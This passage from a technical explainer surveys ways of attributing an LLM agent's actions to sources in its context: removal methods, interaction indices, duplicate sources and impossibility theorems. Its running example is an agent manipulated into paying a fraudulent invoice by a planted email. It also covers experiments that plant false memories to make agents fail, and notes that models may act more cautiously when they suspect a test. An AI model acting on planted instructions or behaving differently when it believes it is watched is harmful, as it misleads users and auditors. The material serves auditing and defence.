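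Another response is to keep the altered inputs realistic. Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed this for Shapley values in 2020, and Sridhar and colleagues list their work among methods that average over plausible replacements. The idea is to fill each gap with material that fits what remains. Sarpong and Commey set out the difference between this and ordinary replacement:

- interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′)], where the replacements X′ for the missing sources don't depend on the sources that remain
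- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where the missing sources come from cases that contain the same remaining sources

Here f is the model's score, x_S stands for the remaining sources, and E is an average over the replacements. The two definitions agree in general only if the sources occur independently.

Suppose the company's prompts contain a certain footer exactly when they contain the note, and the agent ignores the footer. The interventional method gives the footer no credit, since replacing it does not change the agent's action. The conditional method keeps the footer and fills in the rest from real prompts with the same footer, all of which contain the note. It therefore gives the footer credit for a payment the footer did not help cause.

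Researchers call the interventional answer "true to the model". They call the conditional one "true to the data" because the footer does help predict payments. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two real datasets to argue that neither is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. An investigator who wants to know what made the agent pay would be wrong to credit the footer. The conditional answer would be more useful for predicting which prompts are likely to lead to such payments.

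With agents, moreover, a missing source is often quite realistic. Directories go offline, searches miss records, and memory systems fail to retrieve notes.

The invoice row without the directory record therefore shows what the agent would do if the directory were unavailable, provided the investigator leaves the look-up in place and uses the error message that the real directory returns. The agent's reaction to the failed look-up is then part of the effect being measured rather than an artefact. This reasoning is weaker for a prompt with seven of its eight sources removed, because so many failures rarely happen together.

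### A tool that both acts and informs

Removing a whole tool can change much more than removing a record. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* examines an agent that answers questions by writing SQL database queries. The agent can read a business vocabulary, but not the names of the tables and columns that hold the data. One of its tools translates requests in the business vocabulary into SQL, which reveals those names. The agent's instructions forbid it to look them up elsewhere. Without this tool, the agent loses both the translations and its only view of the names.

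To separate the two losses, the researchers replaced the translator with a simple look-up, which gives the table and column behind each business term but writes no SQL. The effect of removing the translator then splits into two parts:

full agent − no translator = (full agent − look-up) + (look-up − no translator)

Comparing the full agent with the look-up version shows what the translator's operation contributes when the agent can see the names in both cases. Comparing the look-up version with the agent that has no translator shows what seeing the names contributes.

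The study used 332 tasks on two database systems and ran each condition three times. These are the percentages of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved in all six conditions:

| Condition | SQLite, 135 tasks | BigQuery, 197 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent with translator | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| Translator and a tool for browsing the names | 79.8 | 75.8 |
| No translator, all names in the prompt | 84.0 | 76.6 |
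| No translator, tool that describes whole tables | 86.4 | 78.2 |
| No translator, look-up for single terms | 88.4 | 83.1 |
| No translator and no substitute | 76.8 | 58.2 |

On BigQuery, the translator's apparent contribution of 6.6 points (64.8 − 58.2) was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it combined two large, opposing effects. Seeing the names added 24.9 points (83.1 − 58.2), while the translator's operation contributed −18.3 (64.8 − 83.1). The agent did better when it got the names some other way.

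The logs contain a likely explanation. In an average BigQuery run, the full agent failed about 42 tasks that the look-up version solved. In about 26 of these, it used the translator successfully but then wrote the final query by hand. In another 11, it asked for a quantity that the translator could not handle.

The researchers then gave the SQLite tables and columns meaningless names, so that the agent could no longer guess them from the business terms. Without the translator or a substitute, Gemini's success rate fell from 76.8% to 22.2%, and the translator's apparent value rose from 3.2 points to 56.8. The translator had become harder to do without but no more useful, since the look-up version still beat the full agent by 8.4 points, exactly as before.

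The comparison is only fair if the look-up and the translator reveal the same information. On BigQuery, the agent saw an average of 13.6 columns with the translator, including 92% of those it needed, and 13.7 with the look-up, including 95%. The two versions also had different instructions, but removing the detailed guidance from both widened the gap on SQLite from 8.4 points to 12.3.

Two Qwen models, tested in four of the six conditions, showed the same pattern. Counting the renamed databases, the look-up version did better in all eight combinations of model and database, significantly in six. But these results cover only one agent on one family of tasks, and the translator failed on about one in seven of the BigQuery quantities it was supposed to handle. A better translator might well have helped.

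The same approach would work for the invoice agent. An investigator could remove the directory tool and put the record directly into the prompt to test whether the agent needs the tool or only the record.

### Checks that reveal artefacts

The most direct check is to repeat the important comparisons with another method of removing the source. If the payment stops both when the note is deleted and when it is replaced with a matched one, a gap in the prompt is unlikely to be the reason. If only deletion stops the payment, the investigator should look at what else the deletion changed.

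Another check is to remove sources that should not matter. Liao and colleagues found that removing unauthorised sources that competed with the target changed its score by 2.05 log-odds on average. Removing the same number of neutral sources changed it by about 0.56 less. Some of that change may not be an artefact, because "neutral" sources in their data can still be relevant. But the result shows that a change of one or two log-odds is not, by itself, strong evidence that a particular source mattered.

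They also rewrote competing sources as harmless background of the same type. Interactions involving at least one rewritten source still made up 47% of the total strength. An interaction can include up to three sources, so many will contain a rewritten one by chance. Even so, a source's presence in strong interactions doesn't show that it was pushing the agent towards a different action.

It also helps to read the agent's output in each condition, not just the scores. In the text-to-SQL study, the larger Qwen model often left out the final bracket of a tool call that contained a long query. The software rejected the call, and the agent repeated it until it ran out of turns. This mostly affected the versions without the translator, which had to write whole queries, and it made the full agent look best. The ranking reversed once the researchers fixed the software to accept such calls.

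Repeated runs of the unchanged prompt are also needed, because otherwise ordinary variation can easily be mistaken for an effect of the removal. In the same study, about one task in five had a different outcome when the researchers ran the full agent again.

A capable model might also treat a prompt full of gaps as a test. If it then acted more cautiously, the payment would become less likely, and the drop would be wrongly attributed to the loss of the missing source's content. Placeholders such as "note unavailable" could have the same effect. Where the model's reasoning is visible, an investigator can count how often it mentions a test or missing material in each condition. If these mentions become more common as more sources are removed, the scores for the prompts with the fewest sources are less trustworthy. A lack of mentions is only weak evidence against the problem, because a model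 may treat a prompt as a test without writing that down.

Correcting the scores afterwards is harder than detecting a problem. Sridhar and colleagues fit a simple linear adjustment that makes a model's answers on altered inputs match its answers on the intact ones. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did on medical images, patient data and exam questions. But it could do harm in the invoice example, where deleting the email should stop the payment, because the adjustment would correct that change as if it were an error and push the payment's probability back up.

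They also found that the bias depended strongly on how much of the input was missing, and fitted a separate adjustment for each level. An investigator can use this finding without fitting adjustments by calculating an interaction separately for nearly complete and nearly empty prompts. If the email and the note reinforce each other only when almost everything else is gone, the interaction is most likely an artefact or a dependence that played little part in the real run.

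## Choosing an interaction index

Even with accurate scores for every subset, an investigator needs a rule for turning them into credit. The available rules differ most in their results when three or more sources work together. The invoice example makes choosing a rule look easier than it is, because its sources interact only in pairs.

An agent might pay a bill only when its prompt contains a purchase order, a delivery receipt and a manager's approval. The score is 1 when all three documents are present and 0 otherwise. People who read audits usually want a short list of single and paired effects, so an interaction index has to either assign the three-way effect to entries on that list or leave it out.

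### Seven indices and their backgrounds

The main indices all build on the joint effect of a set of sources S, measured while certain other sources T are also in the prompt:

Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L), summed over every subset L of S.

T is the *background*. For a single source, Δ is the change in score when the source joins the background. For two sources, it is their interaction, calculated as before but with all of T present. With n sources altogether, s of them in S and t in T, four of the indices are:

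- Harsanyi interaction: Δ_S(∅), the joint effect with nothing else present
- Shapley interaction index: Σ Δ_S(T) · t! (n − s − t)! / (n − s + 1)!
- Banzhaf interaction index: Σ Δ_S(T) / 2^(n − s)
- Shapley-Taylor index, with terms of up to k sources: Δ_S(∅) for sets smaller than k, and (k/n) · Σ Δ_S(T) / (n − 1 choose t) for sets of exactly k

The sums run over every background that contains no member of S. The Shapley interaction index gives each *size* of background the same total weight, while the Banzhaf index gives each *background* the same weight. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) presents the fourth index, designed for people who decide in advance how large a combination they want to examine.

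Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from prediction instead. They look for credits c(T), for sets of at most k sources, that come as close as possible to reproducing the measured scores. The credits minimise

Σ μ(S) · [v(S) − Σ c(T)]²

where the inner sum covers every T inside S, including the empty set, whose credit is a constant. **Faith-Banzhaf** uses the same weight μ for every subset. **Faith-Shap** uses the weight (n − 1) / [(n choose s) · s · (n − s)], which is largest for nearly empty and nearly full prompts, and requires an exact match on the empty and full prompts themselves.

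**Fourier coefficients** compare prompts that contain an even number of the sources in S with prompts that contain an odd number:

F(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(T) / 2^n, summed over every subset T of the sources.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses Fourier coefficients because a few large ones often describe a language model's output well, which makes them practical to estimate for long prompts. Each coefficient is the Banzhaf interaction for the same set of inputs multiplied by (−1/2)^s, where s is the number of inputs in the set.

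A pair among eight sources has 64 possible backgrounds. The table shows how much weight each index gives, in the pair's credit, to the two extremes, where either none or all of the other six sources are present.

| Index | No other source present | All six others present |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 1/4 | 1/28 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 1/12 | 1/12 |
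| Banzhaf interaction, and Faith-Banzhaf up to pairs | 1/64 | 1/64 |

The last column is the background of the real run. The Harsanyi interaction gives it no weight and uses only the emptiest prompts, which are the most likely to make an agent behave strangely. The Banzhaf index depends mostly on prompts that lack several sources, since 50 of the 64 backgrounds contain two, three or four of the other six sources.

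### Three documents, explained in pairs

Here is what each index gives for the agent that needs all three documents. The total to explain is 1.

| Index | Constant | Each single | Each pair | Singles and pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | – | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | – | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.25 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
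| Faith-Shap | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/8 | −1/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Fourier | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

The Harsanyi interactions assign the whole effect to the set of three documents, so a list that stops at pairs contains only zeros. A reader could conclude that none of the documents mattered, although the agent needed all three. The listed terms add up to 0 while the score rose by 1, which shows that the list is incomplete.

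Shapley-Taylor divides the three-way effect equally among the three pairs. The scores add up to the correct total, but the purchase order and the receipt get 1/3 as a pair even though they have no effect without the approval.

Faith-Shap gives each single document −1/6 to improve the fit, not because the document discourages the payment. Adding a document never lowers the actual score. With pairs at 1/2 and singles at −1/6, the predicted scores are −1/6 for one document, 1/6 for two and exactly 1 for three. Faith-Banzhaf doesn't match the three-document score exactly, but its errors for one and two documents are smaller. It predicts 1/8, −1/8, 1/8 and 7/8 for zero, one, two and three documents, so it is wrong by 1/8 every time. Its terms sum to 3/4, or 7/8 with the constant.

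The two interaction indices that average over backgrounds are not designed to add up to the total effect across interaction sizes. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that when an outcome needs n sources at once, the Shapley interactions of all the pairs sum to n/2, although the total effect is 1. One repair is to subtract half of each pair's credit from the Shapley value of each of its two members. For the three documents, this gives −1/6 each, the same as Faith-Shap.

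All eight Fourier coefficients have size 1/8, including the three-document coefficient of −1/8, which the table omits. A helpful source has a negative coefficient because the sign in the formula flips when the source is present. Dropping the three-document coefficient gives exactly the same predictions as Faith-Banzhaf, since both are the best fit when all subsets are weighted equally.

For the invoice, by contrast, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf with terms up to pairs agree with the Harsanyi interactions. An investigator who has scored every subset can therefore first calculate the Harsanyi terms for subsets larger than pairs. If they are close to zero, the choice among the four indices matters little.

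Larger terms matter more often in some tasks than in others. Kang and colleagues ran models on random subsets of their input and measured how much of the variation in each model's score the Faith-Banzhaf terms could account for. For a small model judging film reviews of 8 to 15 words, terms up to pairs accounted for 96%. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions from 8 to 15 sentences, single terms accounted for 38%, terms up to pairs 63%, and terms up to sets of four 84%. Choosing a payment from several records seems closer to the second task.

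Faith-Shap did much worse than Faith-Banzhaf on those questions. When interactions were limited to pairs, its predictions were worse than always guessing the average score. But the test favoured Faith-Banzhaf because it drew subsets with the same equal weights that index uses. Estimation error may also have contributed, since both indices were estimated from samples.

Liao and colleagues consider only interactions among at most three sources, which account for 92 of the 255 possible interactions among their eight sources, and keep the 50 strongest. Unauthorised sources accounted for 15% of the strength of single-source effects. When pairs and triples were included, interactions containing at least one unauthorised source accounted for 35% of the strength. Part of this increase is mechanical, since the figure up to triples was still about 28% when the labels were shuffled at random.

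### What the axioms require

Each index follows from a few requirements, or *axioms*. *Linearity* means that if a score is the sum of two other scores, its credits are the sums of theirs. *Symmetry* means that two sources with the same effect in every background receive the same credit. The *dummy* axiom gives no credit to a source that never changes the score, alone or in combination. *Efficiency* means that the credits add up to the score with all sources minus the score with none. *Interaction distribution* means that when a joint effect needs every member of a set, no smaller set below the size limit receives credit for it. *Faithfulness*, as Tsai and colleagues use the word, means that the credits best fit the scores of all subsets under some choice of weights.

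| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Efficiency | Interaction distribution | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi, all sizes | yes | yes | yes | exact |
| Shapley interaction | yes | no | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction | yes | no | no | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Faith-Banzhaf | yes | no | no | yes |
| Fourier, all sizes | yes | no | no | exact |

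All seven satisfy the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms. Linearity lets an investigator split the log-probability of a call into a part for the tool and a part for the arguments, explain each part, and add the results. Crediting sources in order of arrival violates symmetry, because two sources that affect the agent in the same way can get different credit. The conditional method of filling gaps violates the dummy axiom, as when it credited a footer that the agent ignored.

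The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency, so its values cannot be read as shares of a total, but they do have a simple interpretation, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call the recursive axiom. The interaction of two sources is the Shapley value of one when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is always absent. For the note and the email, this is 0.70 − 0 = 0.70. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) explains that the Shapley interaction index is the only index that satisfies this axiom, linearity, symmetry and dummy, and whose values for single sources equal the Shapley values.

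Another advantage of the Banzhaf indices is that when two sources merge into one, the merged source's Banzhaf value is the sum of the two original values. Splitting the fraudulent email into two sentences raised its total Shapley value from 0.50 to 0.60, but its total Banzhaf value stays at 0.50. The split can still change the values of sources that interact with the email, and the note's Banzhaf value falls from 0.35 to 0.175.

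Interaction distribution keeps the effects of larger groups out of the terms for smaller ones by assigning them to the highest-order terms. Tsai and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a task for eleven people. A person working alone produces nothing, but a group of two or more produces one unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair because people get in each other's way. One would expect a pair effect of about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091 and Faith-Banzhaf −0.113, but Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. Since each person produces nothing alone, Shapley-Taylor sets the single-person terms to zero and divides the full group's output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs.

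When credit goes only to single sources, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. When credit also goes to interactions, more than one rule satisfies all four axioms, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, and these two can disagree. Suppose the payment agent pays when at least two of its three documents are present. Shapley-Taylor credits only joint effects, giving each pair 1/3 and each single document nothing. Faith-Shap credits no joint effects, giving each single document 1/3 and each pair nothing.

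The Shapley interaction index also gives each pair 0 in this case, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a defect. The zero is an average of two opposite effects, and an investigator who looks only at the average would miss both. A pair's joint effect is +1 when the third document is absent, because both documents are needed, and −1 when it is present, because either one is enough.

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, object to efficiency even for single sources. They argue that it undervalues inputs whose roles overlap. In one of their examples, the score is the sum of the strongest member's value from each of two groups. The members are worth 1, 1, 1 and 4 in the first group and 6, 6, 6 and 7 in the second. The member worth 7 has a Shapley value of 2.5, less than the 3.25 of the member worth 4. Their alternative rule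 discards negative interactions and gives these two members 7 and 4 respectively.

Whether 2.5 is too low depends on the question. The member worth 7 would achieve more alone, but deleting it from the full group lowers the total by only 1, while deleting the member worth 4 lowers it by 3. The alternative rule also has a serious drawback for audits. For the invoice, it gives the email 0.55, the note 0.35 and the directory record 0, which leaves out the only source that held the payment back. Chang and colleagues themselves warn that negative interactions need careful handling when a fall in the output is itself meaningful.

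### Counting from the empty prompt or the full one

The *anchor* is the context from which an investigator counts effects. Harsanyi interactions start from the empty prompt and add sources. The same calculation can start from the full prompt and delete them:

K(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(N without L), summed over every subset L of S,

where N is the set of all sources and S is not empty. For a single source, K is the leave-one-out effect. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, call these terms OR interactions and the Harsanyi terms AND interactions. Two simple agents show why. One needs both A and B to make a call, and the other needs only one of them.

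| Agent | Anchor | A | B | A with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both needed | full | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Either suffices | empty | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Either suffices | full | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent needs both sources, counting from the empty prompt gives one joint term. Counting from the full prompt gives two single effects, because deleting either source stops the call, and a correction of −1, because deleting both still stops only one call. If either source is enough, the pattern reverses. Each starting point therefore describes one kind of agent with one term and the other with three.

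Counted from the full prompt, the invoice looks like this:

| Anchor | E | P | D | E with P | E with D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Full | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Here E is the email, P the note and D the directory record. The eight scores and the total are the same, but every joint term has changed sign. The −0.70 removes the amount that both leave-one-out effects include. It does not mean that the email and the note work against each other. A joint term can't be interpreted without its anchor, because −0.70 could describe two sources that depend on each other or two that duplicate each other.

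The full anchor also helps when interaction size is limited. For the three documents that must all be present, it gives each document an effect of 1, so the single effects alone show that all three mattered.

Since real models probably contain both patterns, Li and Zhang split the score into one part described with AND terms and another described with OR terms, and choose the split whose terms have the smallest total strength. This usually gives a shorter explanation. But many splits reproduce the same scores exactly, and preferring a short explanation doesn't show which split matches how the model works.

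An average over backgrounds lies between the two anchors, and can be useful alongside the value at the full prompt. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, use both for robots that act on camera images, joint positions and written instructions. They replace an input during one stage of a task, let the robot continue, and record whether it still succeeds. A negative interaction between an early and a late input, averaged over many backgrounds, suggests that the two overlap or interfere. They then test whether the late input compensates for the loss of the early one by making the comparison with all other inputs intact. For pairs with negative interactions, replacing the early input made the late one about 3.3 times as valuable.

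The choice of anchor can also change an audit's overall finding. In Liao and colleagues' data, interactions involved unauthorised sources more often than chance would predict when measured from the empty prompt or averaged, but hardly more often when measured from the full prompt.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some common attributions can't reliably show how a model would respond to a change in its input. The theorem covers every method that is *complete* (the paper's word for efficient) and *linear*, which the paper defines to mean that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's credit depends only on its own function. Shapley values meet both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along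 a path from a blank input to the real one.

The theorem also assumes that the input can vary over an interval around its actual value, and that some of the comparison data lie outside the part of that interval in question. It further assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, as it does for ordinary neural networks.

Suppose someone sees only the attributions and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. Their worst-case probabilities of recognising a rising model and of recognising a falling one can't sum to more than 1, which is what they would get by tossing a coin.

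The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one input. By completeness, the input's credit equals f(x) minus the average of f over the comparison data. Changing f far from x can give that average any value without changing f near x, so a model that rises near x and one that falls there can assign the input the same credit.

Worst cases might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images. The Shapley method and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods that use only small changes near the input did better on some tables, but not on images.

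The theorem does not apply directly to deleting sources. A source is either present or absent, so there is no interval around its actual value, and the proof needs an input with more than a few possible values. But a similar problem appears even with two sources. Each source has a Shapley value of 0.5 both for the agent that needs A and B together and for the agent that needs only one of them. Deleting A stops the call in the first agent and changes nothing in the second, so the effect of a deletion can't be predicted from the Shapley values alone.

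Direct tests avoid this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if there is a limit on how quickly the model's output can change, evaluating the model often enough will answer a well-defined question about its behaviour. In an example with ten image pixels, if the model responds to small changes in them, about 20,000 evaluations detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For the invoice, a single comparison shows what deleting the note does. The complete set of Harsanyi interactions also avoids the problem, because adding them up recovers every score, but an incomplete list may not.

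The theorem's lesson also applies when a company wants to rewrite a source instead of deleting it. The new note could limit emailed account changes to invoices under $500, require a telephone call, or be worded in many other ways. Scores with and without the current note don't show how the agent would respond to any of these versions, so the company would have to run the agent with the new wording.

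Other impossibility results concern different uses. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Tessa Han and colleagues that every method based on altering inputs has some region where its simple summary fails to match the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. Its only premise is that equally good models can differ in which feature matters more. That is a problem for someone who wants conclusions to hold after retraining, but an investigator of one payment has one fixed agent to explain.

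### Axioms and causes

The case for axioms is that they rule out arbitrary choices. Efficiency prevents an investigator from leaving part of the score unexplained, and the dummy axiom prevents them from crediting a source that never changed the score. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) lists seven axioms that Harsanyi interactions satisfy and presents them as further evidence that the interactions are trustworthy.

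The objection is that these axioms were developed for dividing earnings fairly, and fairness doesn't define causation. Nothing about the payment requires the influences on it to add up to 0.80. Bilodeau and colleagues give this requirement, called completeness, as one reason why methods that satisfy it fail at counterfactual questions. Nguyen also found that judging attributions by completeness can give a different ranking from testing them by altering the input.

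The objection seems right, but the indices can still be useful. If the removals are sound, each Δ_S(T) is a causal effect on the score, because it compares what the same agent does with and without certain sources in a stated background. An index is a weighted average of these effects. The axioms ensure that the averaging is consistent, but the average matters to an audit only if the backgrounds it includes are relevant to that audit. For example, a company whose directory often goes offline has a reason to care about prompts without the directory record, while a court asking what caused one payment may care only about the prompt that the agent received.

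| Question in the audit | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Would the agent have made the call without this source? | Leave-one-out effect |
| Would it have made the call without either of these two? | Change in score when both are deleted |
| Which sources were enough, starting from nothing? | Harsanyi interactions of all sizes |
| How can one divide the whole change in score among single sources? | Shapley values |
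| How do two sources combine when others are often missing? | Shapley or Banzhaf interaction index |
| Which pairs share the joint effects, if single sources may not? | Shapley-Taylor |
| Which short list best predicts the score on other subsets? | Faith-Banzhaf, or Faith-Shap if the list must match the real run exactly |
| Which few combinations matter in a very long prompt? | Fourier coefficients, converted to another index for readers |

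It is best to choose an index from this table before seeing the scores, because someone who chooses afterwards could pick the one whose scores suit the note's author.

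## Duplicate, backup and conflicting sources

Deleting the email stops the payment in the invoice example because the new account number appears nowhere else. Now suppose the agent has the email twice, once in its inbox and once quoted in a colleague's reply. For simplicity, assume the agent always pays if it sees at least one copy and never otherwise.

| Measure | Copy A | Copy B | A with B | What an auditor might conclude |
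|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | – | Neither copy mattered |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | Each copy had half the influence |
| Harsanyi interaction | 1 | 1 | −1 | Each copy was enough, and they overlap |
| Fall in score when both are deleted | – | – | 1 | The payment depended on the email |

The leave-one-out zeros correctly show that deleting one copy of the email would change nothing, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from them that the email didn't cause the payment. The Shapley values show that the email mattered, but a reader might wrongly expect that deleting one copy would halve the chance of payment. The Harsanyi interactions describe the situation best, provided the reader remembers that the −1 only corrects for double counting.

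More copies make all three harder to read. With five copies, each copy has a Shapley value of 1/5, and there are 31 Harsanyi interactions, each equal to 1 or −1. The interactions for single copies and pairs add up to −5, although the five copies together raised the score by 1.

Real documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long PDFs from a benchmark that lists the passage or chart containing each answer. A fact needed for the answer also appeared elsewhere for 19.5% of all the questions, and for 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports. Agents' prompts may well be as repetitive, since email replies quote earlier messages and memory systems summarise old conversations.

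They then took questions with such copies and covered the listed evidence. Depending on the model, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every known copy, 20% to 53% did. A test that removes one passage would therefore often miss that an answer depended on a fact. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correctly answered questions for each of four models. ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, divided the credit. The listed passage received about a third as much as a passage without copies, and all the copies together received about as much as a passage without copies.

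The remedy is to find the copies and delete them together. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model write down the fact in a passage, search for other passages that might contain it, and check each one. Covering the passages it accepted reduced survival to 32–38% in three models. Covering every passage with a matching number or phrase reduced survival further, but hid three times as much of the page and disturbed more answers that had no copies.

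### Harmful memories that hide each other

The same problem arises when a developer wants to find out which stored memories make an agent fail. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, prove a theorem about two memories that do the same damage. Let the score be the agent's success at its task, and suppose that

v(S) = u(S) − Δ if S contains at least one of the two memories, and v(S) = u(S) otherwise,

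where Δ is the harm and u depends only on the other memories. Deleting one of the pair leaves the other to do the damage, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. When the memories are added in a random order, whichever of the two comes first causes the whole loss and the other adds nothing. Each comes first half the time, so each has a Shapley value of −Δ/2. With r such memories, each has −Δ/r.

MeClear estimates these values from 16 random orders and marks a memory as suspect if its value is below −0.05. It then deletes the worst suspect, the worst two, and so on, rerunning the agent each time to see whether it recovers.

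The researchers tested this by planting false memories in records of long conversations. In 285 cases they planted two with the same content, and kept only cases in which either one alone was enough to make the agent fail. Leave-one-out was bound to do badly here, because removing one memory leaves the other to cause the failure. Deleting the memories it picked restored the right answer in 6.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for MeClear. With only one false memory, the methods were much closer, at 87.2% and 89.6%.

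Shapley values may not be the main reason for the improvement. Over all 745 cases, MeClear restored the right answer in 82.3% and ContextCite in 81.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both methods score many subsets of memories instead of only deleting one memory at a time.

The theorem also shows how a fixed threshold can miss copies. A single memory that lowers the success rate by 0.10 has a value of −0.10, and MeClear marks it. If two copies do the same harm, each has a value of −0.05, which is not below the threshold.

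Real memories also don't always share the harm equally. In one case, two paraphrases gave the wrong month for a trip to Italy, and together they lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.50. The theorem would give each −0.25, but MeClear's estimates were −0.094 and −0.219. These estimates used only sixteen orders, which leaves a lot of sampling error. The theorem also assumes that the false memories do the same damage whatever else is present. If the agent doesn't yet have the memory with the correct month, it may fail anyway, so adding a false memory does little further harm.

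### Crediting only new information

One could instead give a source credit only for what the others don't already provide. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score of this kind, called RISE. For a source C_i and an output T, it is

RISE(C_i) = I(C_i; T | all other sources) / the sum of the same quantity over all sources.

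Here I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing C_i improves a prediction of T when one already knows the other sources. It is an average over many prompts in which the sources vary, so it doesn't describe any single payment.

The paper motivates the score with the example of a traveller looking for a café. Person A says to turn left, B repeats this, and C says to take the second right. The traveller turns left. According to the paper, a good explanation should mainly credit A, because B adds nothing to what A said.

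But the formula doesn't do this, because A and B each add nothing once the other is known, so both get zero. The paper proves that exact duplicates each get zero. It also states that adding a redundant source leaves the other scores unchanged, but this can't hold when the new source is an exact copy of an old one, because the old source's score then drops to zero. A developer who shortened a prompt by deleting every source that RISE scored zero would lose both copies of the directions.

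To credit A, the method would have to take the sources in order and credit each one only for what it adds to those before it. The result would then depend on order again, since B would get the credit if it came first. The paper also has a version that scores sources in groups, which would give the pair full credit without dividing it between A and B.

The experiments don't settle the matter in RISE's favour. The researchers measured how much each method spread credit over copies in 20 prompts with repeated or paraphrased text, where a lower score is better. RISE scored 0.50, attention weights 0.29, and a method that deletes text 0.73. A separate breakdown by type of change gives RISE between 0.06 and 0.10 on the same measure, which is hard to reconcile with 0.50. In another test, on 30 prompts with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out had identical results to the last digit, so the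 version of RISE used there seems to have shared leave-one-out's blind spot.

### Backups and conflicts

A backup source affects the agent only when a more trusted one is missing. Suppose an agent takes account numbers from the directory and uses an old memory only if the directory is unavailable. If both contain the same number, the scores are the same as for the two emails, 0 with neither source and 1 with either or both. Both leave-one-out effects are zero, although the agent took the number only from the directory in the real run.

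When the backup *disagrees* with the trusted source, it's easier to detect. In Liao and colleagues' baggage task, removing the current authorisation changed the answer from two bags to four, and removing the old preference as well changed it back. They don't report the answer with the authorisation and no old preference, but suppose it was also two. With a score of 1 for the answer "two", the credit would be:

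| Measure | Current authorisation | Old preference | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 0 | – |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | −1/2 | – |
| Harsanyi interaction | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The model answers "two" when neither the authorisation nor the old preference is present. The authorisation matters only because it stops the old preference from changing that answer. An auditor would wrongly conclude from the leave-one-out effects that the authorisation produced the answer and the old preference was harmless. The old preference could change the answer whenever a search fails to retrieve the authorisation, and deleting the old preference would remove that risk.

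The score for "two" can't show what the agent does instead when that answer disappears, so an investigator should record the agent's action in each run. A switch to "four" points to the old preference, while a request for clarification suggests that no backup took over.

### Knowledge that can't be deleted

A language model also has knowledge from training, stored in its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it processes text. If this knowledge is enough to produce the call, it acts like a duplicate present in every run. The score is then 1 even for the empty prompt, and a document containing the same fact gets zero on every index. Shapley values can reveal two copies in the context because some subsets contain neither, but removing context never removes what the model learned in training.

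A high score for the empty prompt is therefore a warning sign, though the standing instructions could also cause it. In the invoice example that score is 0, so the model's knowledge wasn't enough by itself. If the model may already know a fact, an investigator can change it in the document instead of deleting it. If the directory record gives an invented account number and the agent uses it, the number must have come from the record. This doesn't prove that the agent relied on the record in the real run, when its memory and the record agreed.

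Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested how attributions change when a model learns facts that also appear in its context. They trained three open models on a set of cybersecurity texts. Before and after the training, they used four attribution methods to rank the six passages supplied with each question, three from the training texts and three from other texts. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top places count most. Methods based on the probability of the answer mostly gave lower scores after the training.

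They also used the scores to guess which passages came from the training texts. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing.

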